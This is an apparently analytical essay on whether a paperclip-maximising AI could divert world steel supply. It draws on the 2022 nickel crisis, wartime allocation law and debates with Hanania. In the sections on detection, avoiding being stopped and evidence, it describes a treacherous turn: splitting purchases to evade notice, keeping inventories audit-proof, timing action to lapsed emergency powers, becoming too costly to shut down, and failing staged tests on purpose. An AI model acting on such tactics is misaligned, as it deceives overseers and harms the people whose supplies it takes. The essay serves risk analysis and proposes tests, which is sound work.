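Some invented numbers show why a large diversion of steel might be dangerous for the system itself. Suppose it relies on 1,000 kinds of part, from transformers to crane bearings, and the diversion gives each a 0.5% chance of running out. The chance that at least one runs out is

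1 − 0.995^1,000 ≈ 99%

If the system had two independent suppliers for every part, the chance would fall to about 2.5%:

1 − (1 − 0.005²)^1,000 ≈ 2.5%

Backups therefore help greatly, which favours a system that can plan ahead. But the second figure is too optimistic, because a steel shortage or a long power cut would probably affect both suppliers.

Richard Ngo, replying to Neyer on LessWrong, thought this was a good argument against a system suddenly killing everyone but not against its gradually automating people's jobs. He wrote that people are cheap now but won't be the cheapest option indefinitely. He added that many rulers have obtained cheap labour by enslaving people. Neyer welcomed the first point. He answered the point about slavery by saying that a system would need a single world government to enslave everyone, because people in any country that stayed free would keep attacking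 the system's machines.

Another commenter, Donald Hobson, imagined how a system might escape its dependence. It could earn money by selling computer games, pose as a chief executive who works remotely, and set up a small company that makes robots. The robots could then build more of themselves somewhere isolated, even if they were ten times slower than people, as long as they were reliable. Hobson also saw a tension in Neyer's essay, in which the system cooperates with people, whose goals are completely different from its own, but is too worried about an exact copy of itself to make one.

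Hobson's plan still starts with human suppliers, since the first robots need motors, chips and metal. His hidden company would have to buy these without raising suspicion, in quantities that grew with every new factory. It could much more plausibly hide purchases for a few hundred robots than for the 1.6 million clip machines needed to use all the world's steel.

The argument from dependence also holds only if the system understands what it depends on. Aaro Salosensaari, who broadly sided with Neyer, warned that a system might believe it could run a chip factory better than the existing economy, try it, fail, and do serious damage. A system that overestimated its own repair robots might cut off the engineers who made their parts, and a hospital that needed a transformer could be left without one.

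### Robots that build more robots

How long a system would need people depends on how quickly machines could build the machines that replace people. Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that robots will multiply once AI can do human mental work. He uses standard data on American industry to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year.

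If a mill the size of Donawitz and everything that supplied it doubled once a year, its output would grow from 500,000 tonnes to 2,048 million tonnes in twelve years, more finished steel than the world used in 2025. After six years, it would still make only 32 million tonnes, less than 2% of world use. Most of the growth, and most of the danger to other steel users, would come in the last few years.

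Past emergencies suggest that robot production could grow rapidly. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* found that shocks such as the Second World War and the demand for drones in Ukraine multiplied production growth rates by 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. A similar push would double production of four-legged robots every five to eight months, and of more established designs every 10 to 16 months. Production of humanoid robots has also been growing quickly, but from such a small base that its growth rate is a poor guide to future growth.

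Those figures describe people building robots with help from thousands of other businesses, so they don't show that robots could mine the ore, make the chips and build the next factory by themselves. According to Epoch AI, a new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months to build in China, sometimes as little as six to nine, and more than two years in most Western countries. Robots that worked through the night might shorten this, but concrete would still need time to set.

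The number of robots could grow only as fast as the supply of the slowest-growing essential part. Suppose robots could make everything they needed except one kind of chip, which people made, and the supply of chips grew by 10% a year. After ten years there could be about 2.6 times as many robots as at the start, if each needed the same number of chips. If chips were not a limit and the number of robots doubled every year, there would be 1,024 times as many. A superintelligence would work hard to redesign the robots or make its own chips, so the limit might not last. Until it succeeded, it would depend on the people who made the chips, even if it could make 99% of the parts itself.

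A commenter on the LessWrong post *The industrial explosion* suggested avoiding supply chains altogether with machines made of living tissue. Fruit flies can double their biomass every one to three days, and the commenter imagined merging large numbers of similar creatures into biological robots that could build ordinary mines and factories. If they worked, such robots would make the system much less dependent on people, as Bostrom's molecular manufacturing would, but nobody has the technology to make them.

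Until machines can maintain and reproduce themselves, a system that took the steel the human economy needs would cut off its own supply of spare parts. Once they can, the system would no longer have that reason for restraint. A system that expected this could behave well for years while people bought and built the machines for ordinary commercial reasons.

The scenario's most important assumption is that machines can replace the people who do the work, including repairs. Authority matters more for smaller harms, and companies already delegate enough of it for a bad system to delay a customer's order. But authority achieves little when drivers, fitters and power-station staff stop obeying, and the system can't buy steel from a mill that has shut down. If machines could do all those jobs, a refusal to work would no longer stop production. People who wanted to stop it would then have to cut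 off the machines' power or materials, or take control of them by force.

Neyer suggested that one sign of this independence getting close would be a sealed data centre where machines repaired everything inside, using only discarded electronics that people threw in from outside. In 2022 he thought that was still a long way off. The equivalent for steel would be a rod mill that ran for several years with nobody on site and no spare parts from human suppliers.

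## Whether people could notice the diversion and stop it

Until a rod mill can run by itself, people will be working at every stage between the mine and the clip factory. Any of them might notice that steel is going to the wrong place, but this helps only if someone with the power to stop the diversion finds out in time.

### Who would notice first

| Stage | Who would probably notice first | What they would see | What they could do |
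|---|---|---|---|
| Reassigning | The company's own customers | Late nails and springs | Complain, claim compensation, buy elsewhere |
| Buying | Competing buyers | Rising prices, scarce rod | Bid more, complain to a regulator |
| Diverting | The steel's owner | A delivery that never arrives | Trace it, call the police |
| Building | Equipment makers and local officials | Orders for machines, requests for land and power | Refuse to sell, refuse permission |

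The people who notice first mostly have the least power to act. A builder waiting for nails can't inspect the mill's production schedule. A government could send inspectors to the mill, but it mostly sees national totals, in which one missing cargo would barely show. Late deliveries are common, so somebody would have to connect many small complaints before the government had a reason to look.

Diverting steel is the hardest stage to hide, because the owner knows what should have arrived and when. False descriptions can still delay discovery. Metalnomist's *Trafigura nickel fraud case* (2026) reports that Trafigura, a metal trading company, bought cargoes falsely described as high-purity nickel and is now trying to recover about $700 million.

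Buying is easier to disguise. A system that wanted 2.8 million tonnes of wire rod a year, a tenth of world exports, could spread its orders over the 99 possible rod makers that American producers named to the trade commission. Each would sell it about 28,000 tonnes a year, not much more than one cargo. Every supplier would see a good new customer, and only someone who combined their order books would see the total.

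An auditor might find the diversion most easily, because the accounts would show a large stock of paperclips that nobody had ordered. One 20,000-tonne cargo of steel makes 40 billion paperclips, or 400 million boxes of 100. At 70 cubic centimetres a box, they would fill a warehouse 100 metres long, 40 metres wide and 7 metres high, which would look ordinary from the road. A system that expected an audit would do better to make only as many paperclips as it could sell, and keep the rest of its wealth in machines and steel that an ordinary business might own.

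### The nickel crisis of March 2022

Traders have built very large positions in a metal without the market's operator seeing their full size. Before March 2022, several had taken short positions in nickel, promising to sell it later at a fixed price, so they would lose money if the price rose. The consultants Oliver Wyman, whose review appears in the London Metal Exchange's *LME Group Response to Oliver Wyman Independent Review* (2023), found four short positions of between 78,000 and 144,000 tonnes each. The exchange's warehouses held about 80,000 tonnes, enough for ten days of world demand.

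Most of these positions were spread over several brokers, and some consisted entirely of private deals outside the exchange. Reuters columnist Home (2023) notes that one position involved 12 brokers. When the exchange's managers saw a large position on their own books, they tended to assume it was the whole position. Yet three weeks before the crisis, Bloomberg had reported on the large short positions and on a "mystery stockpiler" said to hold at least half of the exchange's nickel.

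Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed nickel prices up. Traders with short positions then faced margin calls, which required them to hand over more money as security. Many bought nickel contracts to close their positions, which raised the price further and led to more margin calls.

| London time | Price per tonne | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 4 March, last trade | $29,130 | Smaller producers and traders had begun buying their way out |
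| Monday 7 March, close | $50,300 | Managers had decided that the market was still orderly |
| Tuesday 8 March, 4:49 am | $60,000 | Junior staff switched off the automatic price limits |
| 6:08 am | $101,365 | The price peaked |
| 8:15 am | About $80,000 | The exchange suspended nickel trading |
| 12:05 pm | No trading | The exchange cancelled all of that day's nickel trades |

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined the exchange £9.2 million. Its *Final Notice* (2025) describes how senior managers discussed a price cap or a suspension on 7 March, decided to wait, and went off duty without telling the overnight team in Hong Kong how worried they were. That team thought its job was to let genuine trades through, so it removed the limits that were blocking them. It also sent routine notices of the price rises to mailboxes that nobody checked at night.

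The chief executive, Matthew Chamberlain, happened to wake at about 5:30 and saw the price. According to the High Court's *Elliott Associates L.P. v The London Metal Exchange* (2023), the morning's prices would have led to new margin calls of $19.75 billion, and the exchange's clearing house, which guarantees its trades, expected at least five members to default. Chamberlain cancelled trades worth about $12 billion.

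The investment firm Elliott said the cancellation had cost it $456 million in profit, and the trading firm Jane Street put its loss at about $15 million. The High Court ruled against both in November 2023. Elliott appealed and lost again. The Court of Appeal reasoned in *Elliott Associates LP v The London Metal Exchange* (2024) that any contractual rights Elliott had were always subject to the exchange's power to cancel. The Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal in January 2025. Three other groups of claimants then dropped their cases, according to the London Metal Exchange's *Judicial review*.

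An exchange with the right powers cancelled $12 billion of trades in a morning, and the courts allowed it. But those trades were promises to deliver metal, and fewer than 1% of the exchange's contracts end in delivery. Cancelling an order doesn't recover steel that a factory has already made into paperclips. If a system bought rod directly from mills, the exchange would also have no trades to cancel.

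I think the delay matters more for the steel example than the cancellation. Managers watched the price rise by more than two-thirds in a day and attributed it to the war, which was a sensible but incomplete explanation. A system wouldn't need to hide a steel shortage if a war or a building boom seemed to account for it. The exchange has since started collecting weekly reports of large positions held outside it, so it would now have a better chance of spotting the same problem.

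### When a government decides who gets the steel

Governments can go further than an exchange because they can redirect the metal itself. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 American law, lets the government move some orders ahead of others. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS)* (2024) explains that a buyer with written authorisation can put a priority rating on an order. Under *Subpart 11.6* of the federal purchasing rules, orders rated DX go before orders rated DO, and both go before unrated orders. The supplier has 10 working days to accept or reject a DX order and 15 for a DO order.

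Suppose a clip factory has booked a rod mill for all of June, and the government then authorises a priority rating for a hospital building project. The hospital's builder puts the rating on its order for the steel strand inside the concrete, and the strand maker puts it on its own order for rod. If the mill can't fill both orders on time, it has to reschedule the clip factory's. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), suppliers who follow the rules are protected against claims over the delay, so the clip factory would not get its steel on time even though its contract was valid.

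These orders have no legal force outside the United States, and China makes more than half of the world's steel. They also only affect what a supplier does next, so an order could send the next coil to the hospital but couldn't recover coils that the clip factory already owned. The original Act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense.

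The Act is temporary. It lapsed in October and November 2025, and according to the law firm Haynes Boone, agencies could not issue new rated contracts until Congress renewed it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) gives the next expiry date as 30 September 2026. A week after that date, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million under the Act, although funding is a separate power from priority orders. A system that could choose when to act might prefer a time when such powers were in doubt.

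Priority ratings also determine which orders are filled first, but not how much steel each buyer gets. Early in the Second World War, American officials gave high ratings to more orders than the mills could fill, so a high rating no longer did much to help a buyer get steel.

The Controlled Materials Plan, which the War Production Board announced in November 1942, divided up quantities of metal instead. Every quarter, bodies such as the army, the navy and the office for civilian supply estimated how much steel, copper and aluminium they needed. The board compared these requests with what producers could make and gave each body an allotment. Each body divided its allotment among its contractors, who passed parts of theirs on to subcontractors, and the mills filled orders that came with an allotment. If the requests came to 130 tonnes and the mills could make 100, the board had to cut 30 tonnes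 from the requests before anyone placed an order. The government brought the plan back in 1951, during the Korean War.

Under a plan like this, a paperclip maximiser with unlimited money would get no steel unless an official allocated it some. But if it controlled the plan's figures, it would hardly need money. American mills made roughly 80 million tonnes of steel in 1944. Moving 1% of that to paperclip wire would have redirected 800,000 tonnes, as much as forty diverted cargoes. Every delivery would still have gone to its assigned address, and the mills would have been obeying the law.

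The army and navy would have noticed their smaller shares, but they would have had to protest to the office that set the figures. A government that responded to a steel shortage by putting an AI system in charge of allocation could give the system control that it would otherwise have had to gain one mill at a time. People would need a way to check and overrule the system's figures without relying on the system itself.

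### How a capable system might avoid being stopped

A superintelligence could read the nickel judgments, and people who expect it to succeed think it would foresee complaints, audits and emergency powers and plan around them from the start. Bostrom calls the general pattern a treacherous turn, in which a system cooperates while it is weak because cooperation serves its goal, then stops when nobody can prevent it from getting its way.

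A superintelligent system could spend years running honest businesses. It would sell diggers, pay its suppliers and make no more paperclips than offices wanted. There would be no missing cargo or forged orders for an investigator to find. The only thing wrong would be the system's plan to take the steel later, which would not appear in any company's records.

Meanwhile it could become expensive to switch off. Ignoring everything except money, stopping a system on suspicion is worthwhile if

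chance that the suspicion is right × harm prevented > cost of switching it off

Suppose the diversion would cause $2 billion of harm. If the system runs one factory and switching it off costs $10 million, a 0.5% chance that the suspicion is right is enough to justify doing so. If the system schedules a large part of a country's freight and switching it off costs $1 billion, the chance has to be 50%. The same evidence could therefore justify a shutdown in the first case but not in the second. A threat to people's lives would justify acting on much weaker evidence, but officials would still have to believe in the threat while deliveries were arriving on time.

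The system would act openly only once it had a decisive strategic advantage. By then, it would no longer matter who noticed.

This plan makes sense for a maximiser, since a long wait matters little when there is a galaxy of paperclips to gain. But AI companies now replace their leading models within months, so a system that waited ten years would have to survive many replacements or get its successors to share its goal. It might also expect a rival to move first. Both risks would push it to act before it was ready, when people still had a good chance of stopping it.

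### Whether a paperclip maximiser could overthrow a strong government

The writer Richard Hanania, in *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?*, doubts that such a plan could work against a state like China, governed by the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). He calls himself a complete novice on AI and says his confidence is low. His main argument is that extra intelligence soon stops helping with most problems, because they are either too easy to need it, like working out 5 × 5, or too hard for any amount of it to solve, like persuading Xi Jinping to resign and dream of playing American football for the Kansas City Chiefs.

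He thinks taking over the world is among the hard problems, partly because a system couldn't practise it. Computers mastered chess by playing enormous numbers of games against themselves, but that worked because a simulated game of chess is exactly the same as a real one, which isn't true of a simulated government. Societies also get complicated faster than they grow. Three people make 3 pairs, six people make 15, and a country contains millions of people and thousands of organisations. The system could find out whether its model of a society was any good only by testing it on the world it was trying to control.

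Hanania also considers a scheming AI that has no master plan and patiently outwits whoever it is dealing with at the time. He replies that each step is harder than the last, since fooling a few engineers doesn't guarantee it could take over a state. The longer the AI takes, the more time people have to adjust and to build other AI systems to counter it.

If a plan has ten steps and each has a 90% chance of success, the whole plan works about 35% of the time. At 99% a step, it works about 90% of the time. Hanania expects the chance of success at each step to fall as the system meets stronger opponents, whereas people who fear a superintelligence expect it to stay close to 100%, but neither has measured it.

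The system might also be able to practise more than he allows. It could misdirect one coil of steel, see how long the owner took to complain, and pass the loss off as a clerical error. It would learn a lot about shipping offices this way, but much less about how a government responds when half its shipyards run short, because it couldn't test that on a small, harmless scale.

Hanania's question is a practical one for steel, because the largest steelmaker, Baowu, belongs to the Chinese state. A system trying to take most of the world's steel would have to prevail against a government that can arrest managers, close ports and cut off electricity. But a system trying to take a tenth of the world's exported wire rod would never have to confront that government, and the shortage could still do serious harm. A system also wouldn't have to overthrow a government that was pleased with it. Officials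 who saw a productive steel company might protect it from its critics.

A commenter on Hanania's essay objected that a superintelligence wouldn't need to manipulate anyone, because it could invent something like an engineered disease and win by force. The system would then avoid the problem of modelling society, but the objection relies on Bostrom's original assumption that it would have technology nobody could resist.

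Hanania concludes that a clever enough maximiser would see that world domination was too difficult and settle for making its company more efficient. This follows only if world domination stays too difficult, because a system that expected its chances to improve could run an efficient company while it waited.

### What evidence would help

Past cases are a fair guide to how well a system of roughly human ability could hide a diversion. People hid nickel positions larger than the exchange's entire stock, and a seller of fake metal fooled a specialist. Such a system could probably hide a similar scheme for months. But both schemes were discovered, and the courts dealt with the consequences. The main difference is that a company could run thousands of copies of the system at once, and together they could manage many more small deceptions than any human fraudster.

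These cases are a weaker guide to what a superintelligence could do, because they include only schemes that somebody discovered. We can't tell from them how often better schemes succeed. Even a superintelligence couldn't stop the owner of a diverted coil from eventually noticing that it was gone, but it might take steel that nobody was expecting, or give an explanation that satisfied everyone who asked.

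Researchers could test part of this by staging a diversion in a simulated steel market. Human customers, auditors and officials would do their normal jobs with AI tools, while a hidden AI system tried to collect a set quantity of rod. The researchers would record how much it got before anyone became suspicious, and how much more before anyone stopped it. They would repeat the exercise with each new generation of models on both sides. Hanania's claim about diminishing returns would look weaker if the amount collected kept rising, and stronger if it levelled off while the models went on improving at other work.

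A steelworks could run without its AI system for a week each year to keep its crew in practice, and could also record the lost output to measure its dependence on the system. If it lost 5% of a week's production one year and 60% five years later, its managers would know how quickly they were losing the ability to overrule the system.

Forecasting is a third test of Hanania's argument. If he is right, more capable models should soon stop getting better at predicting how governments and markets respond to something new. Steady improvement, especially on events with no close precedent, would undermine one of his main reasons for thinking a takeover would be too hard to plan.

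As with the warehouse experiment, good behaviour would be weaker evidence than bad, because a system that realised the diversion was staged might fail on purpose so that it would be used at a real mill.
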